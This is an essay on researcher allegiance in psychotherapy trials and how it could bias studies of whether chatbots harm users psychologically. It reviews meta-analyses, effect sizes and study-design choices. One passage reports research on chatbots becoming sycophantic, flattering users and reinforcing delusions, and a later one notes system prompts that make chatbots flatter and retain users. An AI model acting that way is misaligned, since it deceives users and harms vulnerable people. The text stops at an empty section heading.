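# Designing studies of AI's psychological harms that withstand researcher allegiance

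## Researcher allegiance and the dispute over chatbots' psychological effects

Researcher allegiance is a researcher's prior belief that a particular treatment, theory or answer is right. Psychotherapy researchers have studied it since the 1970s because trials comparing two therapies often favour the one the team already preferred. The same problem now arises in research on AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Scientists, companies and campaigners disagree over whether talking to chatbots makes people lonelier, more dependent or delusional, and many of them already hold firm views.

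Two competent teams might study whether a companion chatbot makes lonely adults lonelier. The team that expects harm compares chatbot users with people who spend the same hours in a local social group, and finds the chatbot users lonelier. The team that expects relief compares chatbot users with people who receive nothing, and finds the chatbot users less lonely. Neither team has invented data, and both results may be correct, but readers are left with conflicting answers about whether the chatbot does harm, each matching what the team expected.

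### Allegiance, money, fraud and expertise

Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, trace the idea to the psychotherapy researcher Lester Luborsky. In 1975 Luborsky suggested that researchers who believe in one of the treatments they are comparing could unintentionally distort its measured effect. *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent* recounts that a review Luborsky and colleagues published that year took its subtitle from the Dodo bird in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who declares that everybody has won and all must have prizes. If therapies really do work about equally well, the researchers' preferences are one possible explanation when a trial finds a clear winner.

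*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) uses Leykin and DeRubeis's definition of allegiance as "a belief in the superiority of a treatment", usually joined to a belief in the theory of how that treatment works. Theories matter just as much in chatbot research. A researcher who thinks simulated empathy crowds out friendship will look for loneliness, while one who thinks people benefit from feeling heard, even by a chatbot, will look for relief.

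Allegiance overlaps with conflict of interest, a broader concept. The US National Academies, in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, define a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as the integrity of research. The conflict exists even if the secondary interest never influences anyone's judgment. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or students. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, though the Academies do not hold that it is necessarily more corrupting than other interests.

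An employee who studies their employer's chatbot has a financial conflict. A professor who owns no shares but has argued for ten years that technology isolates teenagers has an allegiance to that view and a reputation that depends on it. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) treats allegiance as a non-financial conflict of interest. Authors seldom declare it. Maddox and Berle cite a survey of 1,198 trials in which 793 showed signs of allegiance and 25 disclosed it.

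Researcher allegiance is different from fraud. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Research misconduct* (2024), limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and explicitly excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Choosing the more favourable of two defensible comparison groups falls well outside that definition. A misconduct inquiry would therefore clear both teams described above without resolving the conflict between their results.

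Expertise is hard to separate from allegiance because researchers usually know best the treatment they believe in. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) discuss this problem for psychological tests in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*. People who developed a test may score it more accurately than outsiders and may be better at ruling out subtle confounding variables, so their good results could reflect skill. Lilienfeld and Jones suggest "investigator effect" as a more neutral name than "allegiance effect". In chatbot research, engineers who have built companion programs may produce a better one for a trial, and psychiatrists may notice an early delusion that the engineers would miss. A good study needs both kinds of knowledge, but people with either kind tend to prefer a particular result.

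### Association and bias

An allegiance association is a correlation, across many studies, between researchers' preferences and their results. Allegiance bias is the part of that correlation that the preferences cause.

Suppose ten teams each compare two therapies for panic attacks, a different pair in every trial, and in nine of the ten the team's favourite wins. This association between allegiance and outcome could arise because the teams had used both therapies for years and had come to favour the one that worked better, in which case their favourites would have won whoever ran the trials. It could also arise because the therapies in each pair were equally good and every team gave its favourite the better-trained therapists. *Allegiance Association or Bias?* (2021), a doctoral dissertation, calls the first explanation the true efficacy hypothesis and the second the allegiance bias hypothesis.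 Both could also contribute.

Counting how often researchers' preferred therapies win cannot show whether preference influenced the results or the researchers preferred the better treatments. Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, distinguish a potential confound, a factor that varies with the treatment and might explain the result, from a proven cause. A better test is to have teams with the opposite preferences repeat the same comparisons. If the same therapies win again, the first teams had probably backed the better treatments. If the winners change, preference is the likelier explanation.

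In *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) searched the published literature for matched studies of this kind and found a pattern consistent with allegiance bias in 10 of 19 pairs. Estimates of the association between allegiance and outcomes range from 69% of the variance in outcomes in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) to no detectable link in Maddox and Berle's review of a single trauma therapy.

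### What the two camps expect of chatbots

Harm proponents are researchers who expect a given use of AI to damage users' psychological health. Their main fears are loneliness, emotional dependence and the reinforcement of delusions. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe how this damage might occur. Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so chatbots become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. For example, a user who suspects a colleague of plotting receives a sympathetic answer, which hardens the suspicion. The user then states it more strongly, and the next reply, which draws on the whole conversation, goes further in the same direction. The paper's title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.

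Loneliness and dependence fit the same account. A chatbot never rejects anyone and has no needs, so a socially anxious person may come to prefer it to human company and lose the friends who would have questioned a strange belief. Dohnány and colleagues rely partly on press reports and on patients in their own clinics, and they concede that causes are hard to infer from anecdotes. Researchers who argue that chatbots cause harm do not deny every benefit. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) accept some evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term, but warn of dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

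ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to Dohnány and colleagues, who put the share of people using chatbots for companionship or emotional support at between 2% and 24%. Applied to ChatGPT's users, that is 14 million to 168 million people a week. The wide range suggests that researchers agree little on what counts as such use. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state and found that over half used chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Roughly two to four students in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

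Prinstein helped convene the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition, in North Carolina in October 2026. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. A campaigner at the event declared a "public health emergency", and the coalition's press release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), announced an agenda for addressing "AI's psychological harms". *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026), in the magazine of the American Psychological Association, likewise referred to "AI-induced psychological harm". Such wording treats the causal question as settled. The concern may still be justified, since people often organise against a danger because they have seen it, but any coalition member who finds a null result now has more to lose.

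Harm skeptics expect no such damage, too little to matter, or a net benefit. They point out that many reported associations are small. They also raise the possibility of reverse causation, since lonely and distressed people may turn to chatbots more, in which case heavy use would not be the cause of their loneliness. Someone who starts out very lonely, chats every evening and improves a little may still finish lonelier than the average participant. Comparing only final scores would make that person look like evidence of harm.

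Skeptics also appeal to history. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with the pediatrician Mary Preston, who in 1941 judged more than half of the hundreds of children in a study to be severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Preston compared their listening to the drinking of a chronic alcoholic. Similar alarms had greeted novels in the eighteenth century, and others followed over television. Orben divides the recurring pattern into four stages:

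- a society becomes worried about a new technology;
- politicians encourage or exploit the worry, and leave it to scientists to find the solutions;
- scientists start again almost from nothing, because they lack theories and methods that carry over from the last technology;
- progress comes too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology attracts attention, and the cycle restarts.

This history is a good reason not to mistake alarm for evidence, but a much weaker reason to dismiss any particular finding, because earlier false alarms do not make the next one false. Dohnány and colleagues also argue that chatbots differ from social media and partisan news because chatbots behave like companions and imitate human traits. Orben used the Sisyphean cycle to criticize how researchers work, which does not prove that chatbots are harmless. In a later article in *Science*, Orben and a co-author warned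 that research on digital harms, including those from AI, is stuck in a "failing cycle" too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account, as the University of Cambridge reported.

### The research tools

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to conditions by chance. The groups are then similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the condition or from luck. This answers the objection about reverse causation, but only for whatever the researchers randomised. If they randomise who gets a chatbot but let participants choose how long to talk to it, a link between minutes of use and loneliness could still arise because lonelier people talk to it for longer.

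The comparator is what the control group does instead of the thing under study. The two teams described at the start disagreed largely because one chose a social group as its comparator and the other had its control group do nothing.

An effect size expresses how large a difference is. Loneliness questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual scores, the standard deviation:

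d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If chatbot users average 42 points on a loneliness scale, the control group averages 40 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.2. Researchers can agree on d and still disagree about whether the effect is worrying. Suppose chatbots raised everyone's loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations, scores followed a bell curve, and severe loneliness began two standard deviations above the original average. The share of users who were severely lonely would rise from about 2.3% to about 2.6%. Individual users would probably not notice the shift, but among 100 million users it would add about 280,000 severe cases.

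Preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses and analyses that researchers make before they see the data. It guards against them later selecting the measures that came out well. Lilienfeld and Jones cite a survey of medical trials whose researchers insisted they had reported every outcome. In 32% of these cases, the methods section mentioned at least one outcome that never appeared in the results. A public registry exposes such gaps, although Lilienfeld and Jones add that it helps less when researchers introduce new measures later.

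A registered report goes further because the journal reviews the question and methods and accepts the paper before any results exist, so an unwelcome finding cannot prevent publication. Neither practice stops a team from planning a lopsided comparison and then carrying it out exactly as promised.

An adversarial collaboration addresses that gap. Researchers who expect different results design, run and publish the study together, so an opponent can object to the comparator while there is still time to change it. Lilienfeld and Jones recommended a similar approach for psychological tests, in which rival camps would agree beforehand on "joint ground rules", including which results would count for and against each side. They suspected that getting the rivals to talk to each other might be the hard part.

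### Why blinding offers little protection

Drug trials have a simpler defence against expectations. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who has the drug and who has a placebo, an identical-looking pill without the active ingredient. Expectations then affect both groups alike. Dragioti and colleagues note that psychotherapy researchers cannot run double-blind trials. Therapists know which therapy they are delivering, and patients can generally tell whether they are confronting a feared situation or are on a waiting list.

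Chatbot studies face much the same obstacle. Participants know whether they have spent a month talking to a chatbot, and many will have read that chatbots cause or cure loneliness. The main outcomes are often their own answers to questionnaires about loneliness or dependence, which their expectations can directly influence. Researchers in a drug trial can check a patient's report against a blood test, but they have no equivalent test for loneliness.

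Partial blinding is still possible. Researchers can randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral version of the same chatbot without telling them which version they have or how the versions differ, and a statistician can analyse the groups under coded labels. Some participants will guess which version they have, and the comparison tests only whether warmth matters. To learn whether people would be better off without a chatbot, researchers need a group that doesn't use one, and participants in that group will know they are in it.

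## How closely therapy results follow the researcher's preference, and why

The estimate that allegiance accounts for 69% of the variance in outcomes comes from a review of 29 studies that compared treatments. Luborsky and colleagues inferred each researcher's preference from the published paper (the reprint method), asked colleagues who knew the researcher well, and asked the researcher directly. The colleagues' ratings and the self-ratings agreed only moderately, but each of the three measures correlated with the results, and together they explained 69% of the variance.

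Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. The numbers here were the results of whole studies, so the 69% means that anyone who knew the researchers' preferences could have predicted most of the differences between the studies' results.

Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, found a much lower figure. They combined 30 meta-analyses, statistical summaries of many studies, and allowed for trials that appeared in more than one of them. The average correlation between allegiance and outcome was 0.262, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in outcomes that allegiance explains, about 7%.

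The gap between 69% and 7% is too large to be chance. Fitting three predictors to only 29 studies inflates the 69% somewhat, but the standard correction lowers it only to about 65%, and a rough margin of error extends down to about 44%. The way Luborsky and colleagues measured allegiance probably matters more. They combined three measures, which capture a preference better than one. The researchers and colleagues who rated allegiance may also have known the studies' results, in which case a therapy's success could have raised its allegiance rating. The choice of studies also matters. Munder and colleagues included every estimate they could find, among them several from literatures where earlier reviewers had seen little or no link, so their 7% is the better guide to psychotherapy research in general.

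Both percentages measure how much of the variation between trials allegiance explains, not how far it moves patients' scores. Suppose the effect sizes in one field have a standard deviation of only 0.1. If allegiance explained 69% of the variance in effect sizes, a trial whose researchers scored one standard deviation higher on allegiance would report an effect about 0.08 larger. In a field where the standard deviation was 0.3, allegiance could explain just 7% of the variance and still be associated with a difference of about 0.08. Dragioti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of treatments for childhood disorders in which allegiance accounted for 100% of the true variation between studies. That would be alarming only if the variation were large.

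The textbook formula for converting a correlation into a difference between two groups works only when each data point is a person. In this research each data point is a study, so it would be a mistake to use the formula to convert 0.262 into a d of about 0.54.

### The size of the effect on patients' scores

Dragioti and colleagues came closer to measuring a shift in scores. They took 30 meta-analyses, covering 240 randomised trials, from the Cochrane Database, a library of systematic reviews of medical evidence. Most of the trials compared a therapy with a control condition such as a waiting list or usual care. The team counted a trial as allegiant if its paper contained any sign that an author favoured the therapy, for example by having developed it or trained its therapists. They then compared allegiant trials with the others inside each meta-analysis, so that each comparison was between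 trials of similar treatments for similar conditions.

They reported the result as a relative odds ratio. The odds of recovery are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering, and an odds ratio divides the odds with therapy by the odds without it. The relative odds ratio divides the odds ratio in trials with an allegiant author by the odds ratio in the other trials. It was 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.03 to 1.66. At a ratio of 1.31, a therapy that doubled the odds of recovery in trials without an allegiant author would multiply them by about 2.6 in trials with one.

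Most research on loneliness or dependence uses questionnaire scores, so the figure is more useful in standard deviation units. If symptoms follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, the conversion is:

d ≈ ln(1.31) × √3 / π ≈ 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.15

The interval becomes roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Dragioti and colleagues used the same assumption to convert in the opposite direction, from questionnaire results to the odds scale. The inflation of about 30% that they report applies to odds ratios, and the percentage increase in d can be different. For a therapy that doubles the odds of recovery, d is about 0.38, and adding 0.15 raises it by almost 40%.

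An effect of 0.15 is small for an individual patient but large compared with the effects that matter in chatbot research. It is three times the 0.05 shift that added about 280,000 cases of severe loneliness among 100 million users in the earlier example. If harm proponents and harm skeptics each moved their results by 0.15 in opposite directions, their studies would differ by 0.30 even if chatbots had no effect.

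The comparison is limited because the 0.15 comes from trials of therapy against control conditions, for problems ranging from depression to asthma and smoking, and nobody has measured the equivalent for chatbots. The 0.15 is also an average. Allegiant trials had larger effects in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses and smaller effects in the other 12. Researchers' allegiances were not randomly assigned, so the 0.15 may include real differences in how well the teams delivered the therapy.

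The subgroups give some idea of where the inflation arises. Dragioti and colleagues separated trials that checked whether therapists delivered the therapy as designed (treatment integrity) from trials that did not. They also asked whether the therapy was bona fide, meaning built so that its own advocates accept it as a fair version.

| Trials | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) | Approximate standard deviation units |
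|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) | 0.15 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.07 (0.85 to 1.34) | 0.04 |
| Supportive therapy or counselling | 1.44 (1.01 to 2.05) | 0.20 |
| Other therapies | 2.35 (1.10 to 4.99) | 0.47 |
| An author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 (1.15 to 4.99) | 0.48 |
| Integrity checked | 0.99 (0.62 to 1.56) | −0.01 |
| Integrity not checked | 1.54 (1.01 to 2.35) | 0.24 |
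| Bona fide therapy | 0.94 (0.68 to 1.29) | −0.03 |
| Not a bona fide therapy | 2.51 (1.01 to 6.23) | 0.51 |

The effect was largest where the therapy was not bona fide and where its inventor also trained or supervised the people delivering it. It disappeared where the researchers checked how the therapy was delivered (an integrity check) or tested a bona fide therapy. Both safeguards are inexpensive, but the evidence for them is uncertain. The intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and several begin at 1.01, barely above no effect. When the team tested six study characteristics together, only the integrity check helped explain why the meta-analyses differed, and its result was only narrowly statistically significant.

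An effect of this size can determine which therapy appears more effective. An earlier meta-analysis had found that mindfulness-based treatments outperformed other psychological treatments, but not those with strong evidence behind them. In *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, Goldberg and Tucker rated the researchers' allegiances in the 60 comparisons from that meta-analysis. Mindfulness did better by 0.13 standard deviations overall, and by more where the researchers favoured it. Goldberg and Tucker found no evidence that mindfulness was superior where the researchers had no preference or balanced ones.

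### Better treatments or biased researchers

These figures would look much the same if researchers simply preferred the treatments that work. Leykin and DeRubeis (2009), in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, argued for distinguishing an association between allegiance and results from bias caused by allegiance. They also distrusted the reprint method, in which a reviewer infers researchers' allegiance from a paper's introduction. As Maddox and Berle report the objection, researchers often write a paper after seeing the results, so the enthusiasm in the introduction may come from those results. Berman and colleagues had tested this idea in 1985 by comparing signs of allegiance in researchers' current and earlier papers, and found no significant difference.

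Berman's result shows that preferences usually precede the trial, but they can still be based on evidence. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, a review of trials for borderline personality disorder, points out that a researcher may favour a therapy because earlier studies showed that it worked better. If one therapy really is 0.2 standard deviations better than its rival, and everyone who has used both prefers it, a statistician who corrects for allegiance will remove that advantage from the results.

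Expertise is another innocent explanation. Maddox and Berle cite Hollon's description of allegiance as having interest and expertise in one treatment and neither in the alternative. A team that has practised a therapy for twenty years may get better results with it, and its trial will correctly show what the therapy achieves when skilled therapists deliver it. The comparison is unfair only if less skilled therapists delivered the rival therapy.

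In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether researchers' preferences predict results only because researchers prefer the better treatment. They analyzed 29 direct comparisons, from 20 studies, of trauma-focused therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder, because these therapies appear to work about equally well. If preferences only followed true differences, they should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons. But allegiance explained 12% of the variance in outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35.

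This is good evidence against the simplest version of the true efficacy hypothesis, but only if the therapies are equally effective. Earlier research supports that assumption only roughly. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) compared many kinds of bona fide therapy and estimated that the true differences between them were no more than about 0.20. A difference of 0.20 would be small in a clinic, but it is larger than the 0.15 that allegiance seems to add, so researchers could still have preferred therapies that were slightly better. The results of the trauma studies also varied little, so 12% of their variance is a small shift. The test also doesn't address expertise, because a team could be better at delivering its preferred therapy even if both therapies were equally good.

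Zimmerman and Marcus tested for bias more directly by pairing trials run by teams with opposite preferences. Both trials in a pair compared the same two therapies for the same disorder. They counted a pair as consistent with bias if each team found its preferred therapy superior, or if one team did and the other found the two therapies equal.

Zimmerman's dissertation, *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, found that 10 of 19 pairs were consistent with allegiance bias. These included five of the seven pairs rated as strong matches and five of the 12 rated as weak. The clearer pattern among the better matches is encouraging, although seven pairs are very few. A minority of the pairs looked more like true differences between the therapies.

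Some of the ten could have arisen without any bias, because the criteria are generous. If therapy A really is slightly better than therapy B, and each trial is large enough to detect this only half the time, A's supporters will find A superior in half of their trials and B's supporters will find no difference in half of theirs. In a quarter of such pairs, one team would find its own therapy better and the other would report a tie. A quarter is the most this process can produce, or about five of the 19 pairs. The main outcome was also the researchers' own written conclusion about which therapy had done better, so part of any bias may lie in how they described their numbers. Zimmerman and Marcus call allegiance biases "ubiquitous", but the pattern appeared in only about half of the pairs.

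If researchers simply preferred the treatments that work better, the association between preference and results should be at least as strong in careful trials as in careless ones. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, a 2011 meta-analysis of 79 comparisons by Munder and colleagues, found that it was stronger in the less rigorous trials. *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* (Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues, 2013) examined 39 trials in which each therapist delivered more than one of the treatments. Researchers' allegiance strongly predicted the outcome unless the researchers had tried to control for the therapists' own preferences. Dragioti and colleagues, however, found no clear link with a trial's overall quality, and if anything their estimates showed more inflation in the high-quality trials.

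### An experiment with randomly assigned sides

The researchers in all of these studies had chosen their own allegiances. Randomly assigning professionals to a side is the cleanest way to test whether taking a side changes their judgment, and forensic psychologists have run such tests.

In American courts, experts for the prosecution tend to rate an offender as more dangerous than experts for the defence do. Court records cannot show why, according to Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, because lawyers may hire experts who already favour their side, or experts may come to favour the side that hires them. The same ambiguity affects therapy trials.

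*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013) separated the two explanations. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two widely used risk scales. They deceived the experts about who had hired them, randomly assigning each to believe it was the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations.

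Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, neither their earlier opinions nor their skill could explain the gap. The 0.85 difference was the largest of several, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. According to Murrie and Boccaccini, follow-up surveys showed that the experts knew about allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own. The quality of the evidence may also matter. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* covers a later experiment that randomly assigned experts on witness suggestibility, and its title fits the finding that allegiance predicts results best in weak therapy trials.

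The experiment shows that working for one side can change an expert's judgment, but not how large the change would be in a therapy trial. The experts worked for a paying client and only scored a few files, whereas a researcher may be committed to a theory for an entire career. The experts also used fixed scoring instruments and had no say in the study's design. The closest equivalent in chatbot research is an outside scientist whom a chatbot company, or a law firm suing one, hires to assess users' records.

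### Studies that found little or no effect

Several researchers have looked for an association with allegiance and not found one. In Dragioti and colleagues' data, the relative odds ratio for cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, was 1.07. The interval extends to 1.34, however, so the data are also compatible with the overall figure of 1.31. Dragioti and colleagues suggest that researchers in this field have become better at designing trials. Maddox and Berle cite supporting evidence from a re-analysis by Gaffan and colleagues, in which allegiance predicted half of the variation in outcomes in studies of cognitive therapy for depression from before 1987 but was not a strong predictor in later ones.

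A German scientific board had judged that humanistic therapies, which depend on an empathic relationship between therapist and client, lacked sufficient evidence. Schünemann and colleagues suspected that many of the trials came from researchers who preferred a rival therapy and had included a humanistic one only as a control. They examined 50 studies and found no clear evidence that allegiance affected the results. This finding is more credible because it went against their hypothesis.

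Allegiance made a statistically significant difference for two of the five outcomes. The table gives the humanistic therapies' disadvantage in standard deviation units. The signs for functioning and quality of life are reversed, so a positive number always means humanistic therapy did worse. The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if allegiance had no effect.

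| Outcome | Comparisons | Disadvantage where researchers favoured the rival | Disadvantage in other studies | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms at the end of therapy | 47 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.144 |
| Symptoms at follow-up | 30 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.044 |
| Interpersonal problems | 9 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.002 |
| General functioning | 12 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.140 |
| Quality of life | 8 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.102 |

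All five disadvantages are smaller in studies whose researchers had no clear preference for the rival, and two of them disappear. Allegiance would produce this pattern, and the differences, between 0.18 and 0.52, are larger than Dragioti's average of 0.15. But the evidence is thin. The five outcomes come from overlapping studies, some rows include very few studies, and the team tested more than twenty study characteristics, so a few significant results would be likely by chance. Researchers who favoured the rival also tended to test humanistic therapies that were not bona fide, so it is hard to tell whether the researchers' preference or the kind of therapy they tested caused the worse results.

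Maddox and Berle's null result for cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for trauma, has a similar weakness. In the 17 trials that compared it with another active treatment, each extra point of allegiance was associated with an effect 0.07 larger, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.19. Allegiance scores had a standard deviation of 1.65 points, so a trial one standard deviation higher would report an effect about 0.12 larger, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.31. The central estimate is close to Dragioti's 0.15, but 17 trials are too few to distinguish it from zero. Most of the researchers also showed little preference for either treatment, which left little allegiance to study. Maddox and Berle's warning that an absence of evidence is not evidence of absence fits their data better than their statement that the findings give confidence in the therapy's benefits.

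None of these three analyses could rule out an effect of 0.15. To show that allegiance has no meaningful effect, researchers would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within a range they agreed beforehand to treat as negligible.

In a trial described in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011) compared interpersonal therapy, guided self-help and a weight-loss programme for binge eating at several sites whose investigators had different allegiances. The treatments' relative performance was similar at every site, and Wilson and colleagues conclude that allegiance bias need not occur in well-controlled trials. One trial cannot establish how often the bias is absent, but researchers with different preferences can evidently get the same answer when they follow the same plan.

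### The reviewers' own allegiances

In an overview of 30 meta-analyses, Munder and colleagues found that the association between researchers' allegiance and therapy results depended on whether the reviewers themselves believed in allegiance bias. Their abstract does not give the direction, but according to a 2016 blog post, *allegiance effects*, reviewers who believed in the bias were more likely to find evidence of it.

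This could be allegiance bias among the reviewers themselves. They decide which trials to include and must use judgment to score a researcher's preference. A reviewer who knows that a therapy won may read an ambiguous introduction as enthusiastic. But the rival explanation also applies here, because reviewers who found a strong association in their data had good reason to start believing in it. Munder's overview cannot separate the two explanations, for the same reason that a simple count of winning therapies cannot.

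Many reviewers of psychotherapy trials have a personal stake in the results. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* summarises an examination of 146 psychotherapy meta-analyses, 56 of which showed signs of allegiance. In 50 of those 56, an author had also co-written an allegiant trial that the meta-analysis included. The commentary also points out that Bruce Wampold, who developed the scale used to detect allegiance, has an allegiance himself. He is a leading advocate of the view that all therapies work through the same common factors and that researchers' preferences explain any apparent differences. People who hold this view need to explain the trials in which one therapy clearly does better, and allegiance is a convenient explanation. Wampold also co-wrote the trauma study in which allegiance explained 12% of the variance.

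The literature is still usable, but some of it deserves more trust than the rest. The 69% figure is the most exposed to this problem, because it depends partly on the impressions of people who may have known the results. Dragioti and colleagues had two reviewers rate each paper from its introduction, methods and references without seeing the results, and the two agreed on 216 of the 240 trials. Schünemann's team and Maddox and Berle registered their plans in advance. Murrie's experiment avoids the problem, since nobody had to judge which side the experts were on. The literature lacks a second overview by reviewers who doubt that allegiance biases results, and the blog's author was still waiting for one in 2016.

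## Where a preference enters a study, traced through one chatbot trial

A researcher planning a trial makes many decisions that have more than one defensible answer. Evidence from psychotherapy suggests that much of the effect of a researcher's preference on results comes through these decisions, most of which have a close equivalent in chatbot research. The table lists eight, with choices, nearly all defensible, that would push the result of a chatbot study one way or the other.

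| Decision | Makes harm easier to find | Makes harm harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do heavy users of companion chatbots become dependent? | Do ordinary adults feel better after talking to a chatbot? |
| Comparator | A local social group | Nothing, or a waiting list |
| Quality of the disfavoured condition | A chatbot with instructions to flatter users | A social group without a trained leader |
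| People delivering the conditions | Enthusiasts for human contact run the social group | The chatbot's own engineers help participants to use it |
| Dose and duration | An hour a day for six months | Five minutes a day for four weeks |
| Outcome scale | Looking forward to a chat counts as dependence | Participants rate their loneliness straight after a chat |
| Analysis | Heavy users against light users | An average over everyone, which can hide harm to a few |
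| Headline | The outcome that got worse | The outcome that improved |

### The question and the comparator

A researcher's preference can affect a study before it has any participants, through the choice of what to test. Falkenström and colleagues reviewed 39 therapy trials, which contained 38 comparisons where a reader could tell the treatment being tested from its control. The treatment being tested was cognitive behavioural therapy or one of its variants in 29 of them, and the most common control was supportive therapy. This may only mean that cognitive behavioural researchers run more trials, but much of these trials' evidence on supportive therapy still comes from researchers who were mainly interested in something else. Nobody can measure how much the choice of question matters, because there are no results from the studies that were never run.

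The comparator determines what a positive result means. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* illustrates this with an imaginary "ABC therapy" that reduces depression more than a waiting list does. That result fits the theory behind ABC therapy, but it fits equally well with the idea that any psychotherapy, supportive listener or credible procedure would have helped. Similarly, if a chatbot beats doing nothing, a daily crossword might have done as well. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, addressed part of this problem by having their control group play word games.

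Even a placebo can differ from one team to another. *Biases in research*, by Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis of the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum's method for changing what people say to themselves. In Meichenbaum's own studies, the method had larger effects than in other people's, and the placebo conditions had considerably smaller effects.

### Weak versions of the disfavoured condition

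*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* provides the best quantitative evidence on how preferences get into results. It covers only comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Munder and colleagues also rated each treatment's conceptual quality, roughly how well founded and fully worked out it was, and found that differences in this quality mediated the link between allegiance and outcome. Researchers tended to compare their preferred therapy with a less developed one, which then did worse. Mediation analysis still relies on correlations, so some researchers may have disliked a therapy because its concept really was weak.

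Leichsenring and colleagues describe a trial with a clear imbalance. It compared cognitive behavioural therapy with psychodynamic therapy, which works on unresolved inner conflicts, in adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder. A world expert on the disorder trained the cognitive behavioural therapists for five days. One of the study's authors, whose expertise in psychodynamic therapy was unclear, trained the other therapists for two days. The protocol also stopped the psychodynamic therapists from addressing the trauma directly, although established psychodynamic treatments for the disorder do so.

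Leichsenring and colleagues call this "neutering" a treatment. An integrity check cannot detect it, because the therapists may have perfectly followed a protocol that left out an essential part of the therapy. In Dragioti and colleagues' data, allegiance made no difference in trials that checked integrity, but the adolescent trial is a reason not to rely on that check alone. Someone who believes in the disfavoured treatment also has to read the protocol and agree that it is a fair version.

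Cognitive behavioural therapy can also do worse in a comparison. In a trial of marital therapy, fewer couples divorced within four years after insight-oriented therapy than after behavioural therapy. A critic pointed out that the insight-oriented manual included general techniques that the behavioural manual lacked. A team can therefore guard carefully against one problem and still miss another, since this trial was the only one of Falkenström's 39 that had measured the therapists' own preferences.

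These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because Leichsenring and colleagues chose them as illustrations rather than at random. Most of their examples show cognitive behavioural researchers treating other therapies unfairly. One team member works at the International Psychoanalytic University in Berlin, and the group acknowledges that it is not free of bias.

In a chatbot study, the system prompt serves as the treatment manual, telling the chatbot how to behave in every conversation. A researcher who believes chatbots cause harm could write a prompt that makes the chatbot flatter people and keep them talking, while a skeptic could write one that makes it encourage them to call a friend. Both could then carry out their studies exactly as planned. The choice of model raises a similar problem, because results from an old or unusually agreeable version may not apply to the one people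 are using.

### The people who deliver the conditions, and the dose

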